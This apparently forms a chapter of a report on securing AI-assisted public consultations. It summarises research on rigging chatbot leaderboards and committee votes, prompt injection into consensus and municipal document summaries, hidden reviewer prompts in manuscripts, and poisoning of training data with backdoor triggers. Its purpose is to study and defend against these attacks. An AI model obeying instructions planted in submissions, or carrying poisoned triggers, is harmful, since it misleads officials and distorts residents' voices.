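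The percentages could mislead in either direction. X's data from June 2025 contains about 1.15 million raters, so 5 percent would be nearly 58,000 accounts. But Truong and colleagues scattered the bad raters at random across all notes. A real attacker would concentrate on a few notes, and might need far fewer accounts to suppress those about one company or candidate. The simulated bad raters also recognised helpful notes perfectly, which real ones wouldn't. The experiment did not test attempts to promote bad notes, which bridging is best at preventing.

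An operator could look for targeted suppression by watching for a drop in the share of targeted notes that the algorithm publishes. In the simulation, that share fell from about 20 percent to 1 percent. But the operator has to know which side each note belongs to, and the algorithm's own estimates of viewpoint may be inaccurate. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend an outside check on viewpoint.

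### Rigging a chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength ξ and assumes that:

```
probability that A beats B = e^(ξA) / (e^(ξA) + e^(ξB))
```

A higher rank brings publicity and funding, so developers have a motive to cheat. A consultation that ranked proposals by asking residents to choose between pairs of them would have the same weaknesses.

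The site's first defence is to hide which model wrote each answer, but this defence is weak. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that a simple classifier, based mainly on word counts, could tell with over 95 percent accuracy whether a chosen model had written an answer. An attacker can therefore send prompts until the target model appears, then vote for it. In simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes, the attack needed few votes but a great many prompts, because the site seldom picks any one model.

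| Change in rank | Votes cast | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

With no defences, the attacker's main expense would be the classifier, at about $440. Limiting the number of prompts per account would force the attacker to buy accounts, but that may add little to the cost. If each account could send 100 prompts, moving from fifth place to first would take 2,060 accounts. These would cost about $536 at $0.26 each, the average price of a phone verification in the US. Refusing repeated prompts looks far more effective. The attacker would have to train a classifier for each new prompt, at roughly $2.20 each, so 206,000 new prompts would cost about $453,000.

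That defence works only if a classifier fails on prompts it has not seen. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained to recognise 25 models. Votes rigged with its help still raised the target models' ranks when the prompts were new.

Their more important finding was that an attacker can raise the target model's rank without waiting for it to appear. The site estimates all the models' strengths together, so a vote between two other models can help the target by lowering a rival just ahead of it or raising a model it often beats. With 20,000 rigged votes, the target rose about four places on average when the attacker voted only in its contests, and about ten when the attacker voted in every contest. It still rose five or six places when it appeared in none of the new contests. Some gains took only hundreds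 of votes.

Min and colleagues then tried three defences. Suspending accounts that cast the same vote many times in a row removed 80 percent of the gain from an attacker who always abstained when the target model was absent, but an attacker who varies those votes can evade this check. A statistical test for abnormal voting caught more, but when the attacker made about 20 percent of the votes look normal, the detection rate fell to 20 percent and the attack lost less than 15 percent of its effect. The third defence discarded votes for models that were unlikely to win according to existing ratings. Even at its strictest setting, the attacks still gained six or seven places. This kind of filter also discards honest votes for underrated models.

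A site can also publish a leaderboard with small deliberate errors. An attacker who votes in line with the public rankings to look like an ordinary user will then reproduce those errors, which the site can look for. But the more noise the site adds, the less accurate the rankings are for everyone else. A city could hardly do the same with a public consultation, because residents expect the published totals to be true.

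Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested further attacks on just over 100,000 real votes covering 55 models. Rigged votes equal to about 10 percent of the total lifted some models by as many as 20 places. Gains of two or three places often took rigged votes equal to less than 2 percent. Models were easiest to move up when several others had slightly higher scores.

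Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of rigged votes needed, like the number of fabricated responses in a consultation, grew roughly in proportion to the number of genuine ones. On that basis, a gain that took 2,000 rigged votes in their dataset would take about 100,000 on LMArena's main text leaderboard, which has over 5 million votes.

Some of their attacks need no false votes. An attacker can promote a model by choosing questions that suit it and then voting honestly. By asking questions in Hungarian, the attacker moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. No test for dishonest voting could catch this, because the model did give the better answers. Grouping the questions and giving each group equal weight would reduce the effect, although the attacker could choose a less obvious category than language. The attacker's questions may also end up in later tests or training data, where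 they would continue to favour similar models.

An attacker can also raise a target model's rank by adding candidates. The Bradley–Terry ranking behaves like the Borda count, an election rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. The attacker can therefore help the target by entering more copies of a model that usually loses to the target but often beats the target's rivals. Adding ten copies moved one target from 19th place to fourth. A campaigner could do the same in a city's ranking of transport proposals by submitting near-copies of a rival idea that usually loses to the campaigner's proposal but often beats the others.

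This attack has precedents in real elections. Kiribati has used the Borda count, and researchers have documented tactical voting and tactical nominations there. Nauru uses a version that gives 1 point to a voter's first choice, 1/2 to the second and 1/3 to the third, and the same tactics seem much less effective there. When Fleisig and colleagues adapted Nauru's rule for the leaderboard, the largest gain from added copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

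All these experiments replayed past votes on the researchers' own computers, without touching the live rankings. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no real attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. It already had bot detection and limits on use, and was adding logins and reCAPTCHA tests. The experiments are good evidence of how the ranking formula responds to false votes, but weaker evidence of how many such votes an attacker could get past those controls.

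### Votes in a committee

An organiser can have a committee decide the result instead of basing it directly on public votes. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Living constitutions* for an AI constitution, a document of principles that developers train a model to follow. In the simulation, citizens propose provisions and challenge existing ones, and a committee decides what goes in.

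The simulation has 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. The committee consists of 25 developers, who always act in good faith, and 25 citizens chosen by lot. In each of 100 rounds, 20 citizens propose a provision and 50 review existing ones, which they can mark as contested if they believe there is genuine disagreement. The committee can handle 20 items a round. Honest members correctly judge whether a provision is harmful 85 percent of the time, and hostile members vote for harmful provisions 95 percent of the time.

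Beltoft and colleagues tested two attacks and a mixture of them. In "capture", hostile citizens propose harmful provisions. In "dilution", they claim disagreement about every provision they review, whether or not any exists. The process passed if, in at least 95 percent of runs, at least 90 percent of the adopted provisions were harmless. It withstood capture until more than 55 percent of citizens were hostile, the mixture until 65 percent, and dilution until 80 percent.

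The main result is that the process remains stable with 50 percent hostile citizens if 75 percent of committee members act in good faith. Both percentages describe the same setting. If half the citizens are hostile, so are about 12 or 13 of the 25 citizens on the committee, which leaves roughly 75 percent of all committee members acting in good faith.

Whether a harmful provision passes depends heavily on how many of the 50 seats hostile members hold. Hostile members vote for it 95 percent of the time, and honest members wrongly approve it 15 percent of the time, so with h hostile members it gets on average 0.95h + 0.15(50 − h) votes. It needs 25. With 12 hostile members it gets about 17 and fails, and with 22 it gets about 25 and can pass. If all 50 seats were filled by lot and half the citizens were hostile, it would get 27 or 28. In a separate test, Beltoft and colleagues gave developers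 75 percent of the seats, and almost no harmful provisions got through even when every citizen was hostile. However, citizens could then never outvote the developers.

Dilution does more damage than its 80 percent threshold suggests, because the threshold is based only on harmful provisions that get in, not on good ones that are kept out. The 20 new proposals already take up the committee's whole capacity each round, so every false claim of disagreement lengthens the queue. Averaged over all levels of hostility, 2,737 items were still waiting at the end under dilution, compared with 444 under capture. Only 40 percent of harmless proposals made it into the document under dilution, compared with 67 percent under capture. The committee also recognised only 46 percent of genuine disagreements, largely because false claims crowded them out. Even with no hostile citizens, 465 items were left waiting.

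This is an agent-based simulation, a program in which many simulated people follow set rules and the researcher observes the combined effect of their actions. It can show what follows from the rules, including effects that are hard to foresee, such as a queue that shuts out good proposals. It can also show which assumption matters most, in this case the number of committee members acting in good faith. But it can't show whether the assumptions are true. Beltoft and colleagues set the number of hostile developers to zero and did not let hostile citizens coordinate, so the simulation is not evidence that a real committee would be safe from a dishonest developer or an organised campaign.

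Beltoft and colleagues also chose the voting and proposal rates themselves, whereas Truong and colleagues adjusted theirs until the simulated ratings matched the mix of ratings on X. The 55 percent threshold would change if honest members were right 70 percent of the time instead of 85 percent. With 12 hostile members, a harmful provision would then get about 23 votes, close enough to the 25 needed that some would pass by chance.

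A city planning its own committee could first measure some of these numbers by giving prospective members test proposals and recording how often they spot a harmful one and how long each decision takes. If the committee can decide only 20 items a week and residents already submit 20, a few people filing false objections could overload it. To prevent this, the city would need either more staff time or a limit on objections per resident.

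## Submissions that give the model instructions

Votes and formal objections have a fixed form, but a letter can contain any text, including instructions to the model that will summarise it. If the model follows them, a single resident can distort the summary without fake accounts or an organised campaign.

### Why the model can't keep letters and instructions apart

Prompt injection works because the operator's prompt and the public's letters reach the model as one text. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the summarising program, which usually just joins the two before sending them.

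Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers largely fixed by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no equally reliable separation. A program can put markers around a submission and tell the model to treat everything between them as data, but the markers and that instruction are also text, and training a model to follow them doesn't guarantee that it always will.

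The city can't block text that gives the model instructions at the point of submission, because the form has to stay open to everyone. It can't ban requests either, since letters to officials commonly contain them.

### The main kinds of injection

The simplest injection adds a new task to the end of an ordinary text. A slightly more elaborate one first tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. In a completion attack, the text includes a fake answer to the original task, so that the model treats that task as finished and moves on to the attacker's. Attackers can combine these methods, or use software to search for character strings that trigger the behaviour they want. These strings often look like damaged computer code, so an official who noticed one might mistake it for a file error.

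In a consultation, an attacker might want the summary to exaggerate one view, leave others out or cover an irrelevant subject. The attacker can achieve some of these aims without giving the model instructions. For example, a resident could attach a page with a false figure for bus journeys and hope the summary repeats it as fact. This is harder to stop than an explicit instruction because nothing in the text looks like a command.

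### Replacing one opinion in a group of five

In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) measured how far one injected text can move a consensus statement. The chapter on these attacks is based on a paper with Zambrano, Grandi and Hidalgo.

The opinions came from an experiment that Tessler and colleagues ran in Britain in 2023. Groups of about five people wrote their views on questions such as whether to introduce a universal basic income, and a language model drafted a statement for each group. Gudiño-Rosero kept the 301 questions that began with "Should" and used 62 of them to test attacks.

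For each test, a model wrote a consensus statement from the genuine opinions. The researchers then replaced one opinion with an injection and had the model write the statement again. A separate classifier labelled each statement as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing with it or being ambiguous. The misalignment rate is the share of pairs in which the label changed.

The researchers used up to 80 injections per question. Each contained either an instruction to ignore the task or a fake answer, and each pushed for either agreement or disagreement. For each of these four combinations, they used 20 texts, four in each of five styles: direct orders, claims that agreement was impossible, emotional appeals, invented expert endorsements and false statistics. They tested seven models, all either small enough to run on a single powerful graphics processor or cheap to use online. After they excluded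 cases in which the original statement didn't match the group's majority, 35,521 pairs remained.

| Original statement | Attacks pushing agreement | Attacks pushing disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 79.2% moved to agreement | 49.2% moved to disagreement |
| Disagreed | 58% moved to agreement | Not applicable |
| Agreed | Not applicable | 35.3% moved to disagreement |

In all seven models, injected instructions changed answers most easily on ambiguous statements, probably because evenly balanced opinions give a model little reason to favour either answer. A close consultation is therefore vulnerable to injection as well as to fabricated responses. It was also easier to shift the models towards yes than towards no, which in the city's case would favour supporters of the charge.

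Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals, invented endorsements or false statistics. This ranking suggests that the models treated a participant's text as the operator's instructions. If the text had persuaded them, the endorsements and statistics might have worked better. A filter for misinformation or heated language would probably miss the most effective attacks.

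The researchers matched each question to the parties' 2024 manifestos. In nearly all the models, attacks were more successful when they supported the positions of right-wing unionist parties, such as the Conservatives and Reform UK, than those of left-wing pro-independence parties, such as the Scottish National Party and Sinn Féin. The cause is unclear, and the parties took positions on different questions, so the subject matter may explain some of the gap. But a city shouldn't assume that attacks from opposite sides will cancel out.

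An earlier version of the research, *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025), also found that statements about education, green policies and environmental regulation were easier to shift than those about public spending or infrastructure. A charge on cars could belong to either group.

The 79.2 percent figure probably overstates the effect of the instructions. Suppose a group has two people in favour, two against and one undecided. If the injection overwrites the undecided opinion and the model reads it as support, three of the five are now in favour, and a statement of agreement is correct. An ordinary opinion in favour would have had the same effect. The researchers compared each attacked statement only with the original. A further comparison, with an ordinary opinion on the attacker's side in place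 of the injection, would have separated the effect of the instructions from the effect of adding a supporter.

### Adding defences one at a time

Gudiño-Rosero tested defences on one of the seven models, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. Each row of the table adds a layer of defence to those in the row above.

| Defence | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Injection detector | 47.7% |
| Opinions reduced to structured records | 41.6% |
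| Training to tally positions before writing | 20.2% |

The detector was GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, a model that checks text against a written policy. It checked each opinion separately, and the software replaced any opinion it flagged with a note that the opinion had been deleted. The detector caught 99.3 percent of the injections and flagged none of the genuine opinions.

In the second layer, a classifier recorded whether each participant agreed, disagreed or was ambiguous, and another language model rewrote the reasons as bullet points. The model drafting the statement received only these records. This removes most of the attacker's wording, but the bullet points are free text, so an instruction could survive the rewriting.

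The third layer retrained the drafting model with reinforcement learning. The model had to list every participant's position, add them up, apply a majority rule and only then write the statement. Training rewarded it for using the required layout, staying close in meaning to the statement written without an attack, and matching the majority.

### Why catching the injections wasn't enough

The detector missed about 0.7 percent of injections. Even if all of those had worked, they would explain less than one percentage point of the 47.7 percent misalignment that remained. Nearly all of that misalignment must have come from cases in which the detector detected the injection.

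This is partly because deleting an opinion changes the group. If three people favour a proposal, two oppose it and the injection overwrites one supporter's opinion, deletion leaves two on each side, and it is no longer clear which statement is correct. The researchers allowed for this by recalculating the majority from the remaining opinions, but the model still had to detect that the answer had changed.

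Even without an attacker, 63 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's statements didn't match the majority rule when Gudiño-Rosero compared them. The researchers excluded those failures from the attack test, but only for the original groups. When the detector deleted an opinion, it created a new group, and nothing ensured that the model could summarise that group correctly.

The results for other defences support this explanation. Two methods of training or adjusting the model specifically to resist injections left the misalignment rate at 46 to 47 percent, about the same as using the detector alone. Keeping the detector and the structured records, and giving an unmodified model a calculator for the tally, lowered the rate to 29.6 percent. Better counting therefore accounts for much of the full defence's improvement.

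Some of the remaining errors can't have come from following the attacker's instructions. With all three layers in place, 21.1 percent of ambiguous statements moved to agreement when the injection was pushing for disagreement. The researchers had also left ambiguous cases out of the tally training because they made it unstable, so that training didn't cover the groups that were already most vulnerable.

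This is a strong reason for the city not to let a language model do the arithmetic. If the form has boxes for "in favour" and "against", ordinary software can count them and put the total on the dashboard. An injection could then change how the summary describes the arguments, but not the 40 percent. If the form has no boxes, the model can label each letter separately from a fixed list, and the software can count the labels. An injection then normally spoils only one label.

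### Changes when nobody attacks

The full defence also changed the position of about 15 percent of statements when there was no injection. If the city's model summarised the responses in 20 batches of 500 and behaved the same way, the defence alone would change the position of about three summaries.

Whether those changes are mistakes depends on which statements the researchers compared. If they kept only cases in which the undefended model had matched the majority, every change was an error under their rule. If they included all cases, some changes were corrections, but the defended model still matched the majority in at most about 52 percent of cases, because the undefended model matched it in about 37 percent and only 15 percent of the statements changed.

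Errors can also be concentrated in certain cases, which an average doesn't show. In the 2026 revision of the earlier paper, Gudiño and colleagues scored each group from −1 (everyone disagrees) to 1 (everyone agrees). With the defence on, fewer than 20 percent of attack-free statements changed position at most scores, but roughly 55 to 80 percent did near −0.5, the score of a group with three opponents and one supporter. They also found that the detector and structured records without the tally training sometimes did worse than no defence when opinions were almost evenly split.

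A detector can harm honest respondents more directly by deleting what they wrote. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard made no such mistakes in this test, but its instructions included a rule that participants must not mention AI. A resident who objects to software reading her letter would break that rule. The test also had few genuine texts, probably around a thousand. The true false positive rate could still be about 0.3 percent by the rule of three used earlier, or 30 of the city's 10,000 responses.

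Such small rates matter because injections are likely to be rare. When Jacob and colleagues set their detector to flag only 0.1 percent of harmless texts, it caught 65.3 percent of attacks. The best earlier detector caught 9.4 percent. If 20 of the city's responses contained injections, their detector would catch about 13 of them and wrongly flag about ten others, so nearly half of the flagged responses would be harmless. These results date from January 2025 and newer detectors may do better, but such a high share of false alarms is a reason to send flagged responses to an official instead of deleting them.

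Attackers could also exploit automatic deletion. Someone who wanted to silence a genuine campaign could slip an instruction into the template letter it gives its supporters. If 800 people signed the letter without noticing the instruction, the detector might delete all 800 submissions.

### How far the results apply

The seven models are small, and Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024. A larger or newer model may follow planted instructions less often and count more accurately, so the city shouldn't use 79.2 percent as an estimate for the model it buys. The order of the results is more likely to hold for that model, particularly the finding that evenly divided groups are easier to move.

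Group size matters too. The injected text is a fifth of the evidence in a group of five, but one part in 500 in a batch of 500 letters. A larger batch might dilute a false opinion, since 499 other people contradict it, but it might not dilute an instruction in the same way, because a model that follows the instruction is no longer weighing opinions. The experiment can't show whether this happens, and the answer may vary between models.

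The researchers chose the majority rule, and it isn't the only reasonable standard for a consensus statement. If a group is split three to two, a good mediator might describe the terms on which both sides could accept the proposal, and the classifier could label that statement ambiguous. The Habermas Machine, the model that Tessler and colleagues built for the original experiment, broke the majority rule in 56 percent of its statements. Participants still preferred its statements to those of human mediators more often than not. A system trained to follow the majority might resist attacks better but write statements that fewer people accept.

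The attacks were fairly simple. The researchers wrote 40 basic texts in plain English and filled in the subject of each question. They didn't test strings designed for machines, or attackers who keep rewriting a text until it gets through. Gudiño-Rosero argues that once a detector is public, attackers will study it and write around it. The 99.3 percent figure therefore measures how well the detector handles these 40 texts and close variations on them. The tally training also has an untested weakness. It rewarded the model for its final answer, so the model may have learned a shortcut that usually gives the right answer without reliably following the rule.

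### A test on a municipal assistant

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots*, Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano (2026) used newer models and longer inputs. They built a mock assistant that reads applications for three real municipal aid schemes, summarises each file, checks it against the scheme's rules and sends it to the right department. It ran on fast or small versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemini and Mistral.

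The researchers tried to make the assistant approve an unqualified applicant, mark missing requirements as met, state false facts in its summary, misroute the file, reveal its internal rules, or insert fraudulent payment details. They placed the injected instructions in free text, form fields, attachments, tables, and hidden text or metadata. They tested the assistant on 3,000 attacks and 1,000 honest files.

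The study compared four defences with an unprotected assistant. Datamarking puts markers between the words of an applicant's text to show the model which text is untrusted. Delimiting encloses the text and adds an instruction to give it lower priority than the operator's instructions. A guardrail screens the text for instructions before the model reads it. The fourth defence combines the other three.

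| Defence | All attacks that worked | Misrouting | False summary | Honest files handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 38% | 8% | 80.5% |
| Datamarking | 11.5% | 33% | 3% | 59.0% |
| Delimiting | 10.8% | 26% | 6% | 78.0% |
| Guardrail | 5.3% | 2% | 8% | 80.5% |
| All three | 2.3% | 2% | 5% | 59.0% |

The guardrail nearly eliminated misrouting, which depends on giving the model an order, but had no measurable effect on false summaries. In many of the false summaries, the model repeated a plausible number from an attachment as if it were official, such as a lower income than the applicant had declared on the form. Cisneros-González and colleagues hypothesise that the defences failed because they look for suspicious instructions and don't check where a fact came from. Each figure for false summaries comes from 100 attempts, so the differences between defences could be due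 to chance, and the model that judged the results tended to overcount this kind of success.

An aid office can compare the summary with the income on the form, but the city has no official record of how many residents would lose a bus connection, so its summary should attribute such claims to the people who made them. "Three respondents said the charge would cut journeys by half" is accurate even if the figure is false.

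Combining all three defences stopped the most attacks but also caused many more mistakes in honest files. If 100 of 10,000 files contained injections, the combined defence would prevent about 14 successful attacks and cause about 2,100 additional mistakes in honest files. The guardrail would prevent about ten or eleven attacks with no measured loss of accuracy. A file counted as correct only if the eligibility decision and every checklist item were right, so many of the mistakes may have been small. Even so, an office that judged the defences only by attacks stopped would choose the combined defence, which would make its ordinary work much worse.

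The success rates can also replace the earlier assumption that every hidden instruction works. If an attacker put ten files into each batch of 500, and each file had an independent 8 percent chance of distorting the summary, at least one would work in 57 percent of batches. With all three defences, the chance per file would be 5 percent, and at least one would work in 40 percent of batches. The real chances are probably lower, because ten similar files sent to the same model are likely to fail together. Overall success rates ranged from 1.9 to 15.1 percent across models, so the choice of model may protect the city as much as any of these defences.

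The study tested only a simple guardrail and attackers who didn't adapt to failure. No officials took part, so it doesn't show how many false outputs a person would have caught. It appeared in *Street Art & Urban Creativity*, an unusual place for computer security research, although the researchers say they have released their materials for others to check.

### Hidden instructions in papers and web pages

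People have already tried this outside laboratories. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examined 18 academic manuscripts, posted on a public server, with hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Some of the instructions were just demands for a positive review, while others set out a detailed framework for the evaluation. Authors could include such text during review and remove it before publication. The city should therefore keep each file exactly as it arrived, even if a respondent later sends a corrected version.

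The presence of a hidden instruction in a submission does not prove that it affected the model's output. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test in which researchers added a hidden instruction of this kind to papers and had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, review them five times. The model still mentioned weaknesses, despite the instruction not to. Its reviews were favourable with or without the instruction, so the scores had little room to rise. Papers that the model would otherwise have rejected would have made a better test. A city would have the same problem if it tested a hidden instruction to record support by putting it in a letter that already supported the charge.

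Publishers' rules on AI review also differ. When the 18 manuscripts were discovered, Elsevier's rules banned AI from peer review, while Springer Nature's allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. An author who hides an instruction in a manuscript can't know whether software will read it. But if a city has announced that a model will read every response to a consultation, an attacker can be sure that a model will read the instruction.

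Injections also appear on the open web, but they are rare. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. They also tested 13 models on such material. Smaller models given the page as plain text complied up to 8 percent of the time. Compliance was lower when the input kept the page's structure.

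That difference matters for the city because its software turns PDFs into plain text before the model reads them, which makes white text on a white page look the same as any other text. In the municipal test, injections in hidden text and metadata succeeded least often, at 4.7 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for visible free text. But the researchers supplied hidden text as a separate part of each file's record instead of extracting it from a real PDF, which may have made it easier for the models to ignore. The city could find much of the hidden text before any model reads it by comparing the words extracted from each file with the words visible on the page.

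## Poisoned training data, archives and feedback

White text hidden in a respondent's PDF might not change the city's summary but still affect its chatbot a year later, when the city trains the chatbot on the archive. Unlike an injected instruction, poisoned data keeps affecting a model after training, so it can change the answers given to residents who did not take part in the consultation.

### How public input gets into a model

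Outsiders can contribute material at every stage of a language model's development and use. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection, most of it from the web. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of examples of how it should behave, and developers often adjust it further using people's ratings of its answers. A finished chatbot may also use retrieval, in which software searches an index of documents for each question and gives the model the passages it finds.

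| Route | What an outsider controls | What it takes to undo the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | A web page, or a comment under someone else's | Training a new model without it |
| Wiki snapshot | An edit that is still live when the site makes its snapshot | Correcting the snapshot, then training a new model |
| Published comment archive | A consultation response | Removing it from the archive and every copy, then training a new model |
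| Retrieval index | Any page or file the search covers | Removing it from the index |
| User ratings | The question and the rating, but not the answer | Discarding the ratings and training again |

Many training collections start from Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive. It holds over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion every month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) concludes that strangers' comments on ordinary web pages, as distinct from letters to regulators, can get into training data through this archive. A scan of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl found comments on 3.4 percent of them. If that share holds for everything Common Crawl collects, it picks up 100 to 170 million pages with comments every month, though moderators and developers' filters will remove some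 of the text.

Consultation archives may be more useful to an attacker than blog comments, because a developer who filters out untrustworthy websites will probably keep government ones. Published archives are also easy to copy, so if OMB took down a falsely attributed comment on the grants rule, the comment would survive in collections like the one Marcum and Haddad analysed.

Schroeder and colleagues predict that AI swarms will flood the web with invented conversations and that later models will learn from them. They argue for this without measuring it, but researchers have tested several of the steps it depends on.

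### Two attacks on web datasets

Much early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how an attacker could do this in practice.

Their first attack changes a page after a dataset has listed it. Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions, because copying hundreds of millions of pictures would be expensive and could break copyright or privacy law. Each user of the list downloads the pictures separately. Web domains expire when their owners stop paying for them, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and serve different pictures to anyone who downloads the dataset later. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the list's compiler and its users see different content.

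At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 percent of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. In a test on their own computers, researchers replaced only 1,000 images and made the model misclassify the target picture 60 percent of the time. They also bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no pictures from them and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

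The second attack, frontrunning, requires control of a page for only a few minutes. Volunteers usually remove vandalism from Wikipedia quickly, but developers train on snapshots of the site. At the time, English Wikipedia made a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker who edits the article just before that moment puts false text in the snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer soon corrects the live page.

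Carlini and colleagues estimated, without editing any articles themselves, that an attacker could get changes into 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2 percent and the highest was 25.3 percent. They doubt that anyone would reach these rates in practice, since Wikipedia can limit how fast people edit and block abusive addresses, but an attacker who cared about only a dozen articles wouldn't need to.

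Most of the fixes since then concern split-view poisoning. Maintainers of six of the ten datasets now publish a hash for each image, a short code, computed from the file, that changes if the file does. The most popular download tool has an option to check the hashes. However, three large datasets were released without hashes after the first version of the paper. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the frontrunning weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change in how Wikipedia makes its snapshots. They also looked for real split-view attacks on two datasets and found none.

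The city could recreate both weaknesses without noticing. If it archives a respondent's link to a web page instead of saving the page, the respondent can rewrite the page before the chatbot is trained on it. If it announces that it will export the archive at midnight on the closing date, someone can submit false letters at 11:55 p.m. The export will still contain those letters after staff delete them from the live database the next morning.

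### Why 250 documents can be enough

Researchers used to measure poisoning mainly as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for instance, tested an attacker who controlled 0.1 percent of it. Developers train larger models on more data, so an attacker would have to poison more documents to reach the same percentage, which suggested that the largest models were the safest.

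Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack needed about the same number of poisoned documents at every model size they tested. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250.

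The table compares that result with the older assumption. The third column uses the average length of the poisoned documents, 1,680 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed to fill 0.1 percent | Documents that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 23,800 | 250 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,300 | 250 |
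| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 250 |

An attacker could write 250 documents in a few days, whereas 155,000 would require a publishing operation. Adding clean data doesn't weaken the attack, and it makes the poisoned documents harder to find. If every document in the largest training set were 1,680 tokens long, about one in 620,000 would be poisoned, and someone who read 100,000 at random would have a 15 percent chance of seeing one.

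Small archives are easier to defend. If an attacker added 250 poisoned letters to the city's 10,000, one letter in 41 would be poisoned. An official who read 100 at random would have a more than 90 percent chance of seeing at least one, but might not recognise it as poisoned.

The poisoned documents in this experiment would have been easy to recognise. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining using perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. A rise of 50 means the text is noticeably damaged. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in the models given 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

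The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in two other tests. In one, a partly trained model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, Llama 3.1 8B learned during fine-tuning to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the trigger worked. The fine-tuning result is more relevant to the city, which will adapt an existing model to its archive rather than train one from scratch. It suggests that having many genuine letters won't be enough to protect the chatbot.

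None of this shows that 250 documents can change a model's political views. Probably very little in the training data contradicted the link between the trigger and gibberish. A model's account of congestion charging draws on far more material, which the planted documents would have to outweigh. The change would also have to appear in answers to ordinary questions with no trigger. Souly and colleagues didn't test anything like this, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. Press reports sometimes leave out these limits. *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech article on Russian propaganda from volny.centrum.cz, presents the study as proof that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model.

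Souly and colleagues cite an older experiment that is closer to comment sorting. In 2023, Wan and others used as few as 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples to make a model treat a chosen word or phrase as negative. If the city fine-tuned a sorting model on old responses and staff corrections, a similar attack might make the model classify any letter naming a particular residents' association as opposed to the charge.

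The 250-document result has other limits. The largest model in the study is small by current standards. The researchers didn't check whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it.

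Poisoned documents also have to reach the training set. Some developers now have a model rewrite web text before they train on it, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found that only some kinds of poison survive the rewriting. To get 250 documents into the training set, an attacker who expected one in ten to get through would have to plant 2,500.

### Propaganda written for chatbots

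The best-known apparent attempt to influence models through the web is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites unrelated to the newspaper Pravda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, reports that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 and that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites copy their material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and others.

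Few people seem to read the sites. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded that the intended readers were machines and called the tactic "LLM grooming". However, its researchers write only of the network's "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

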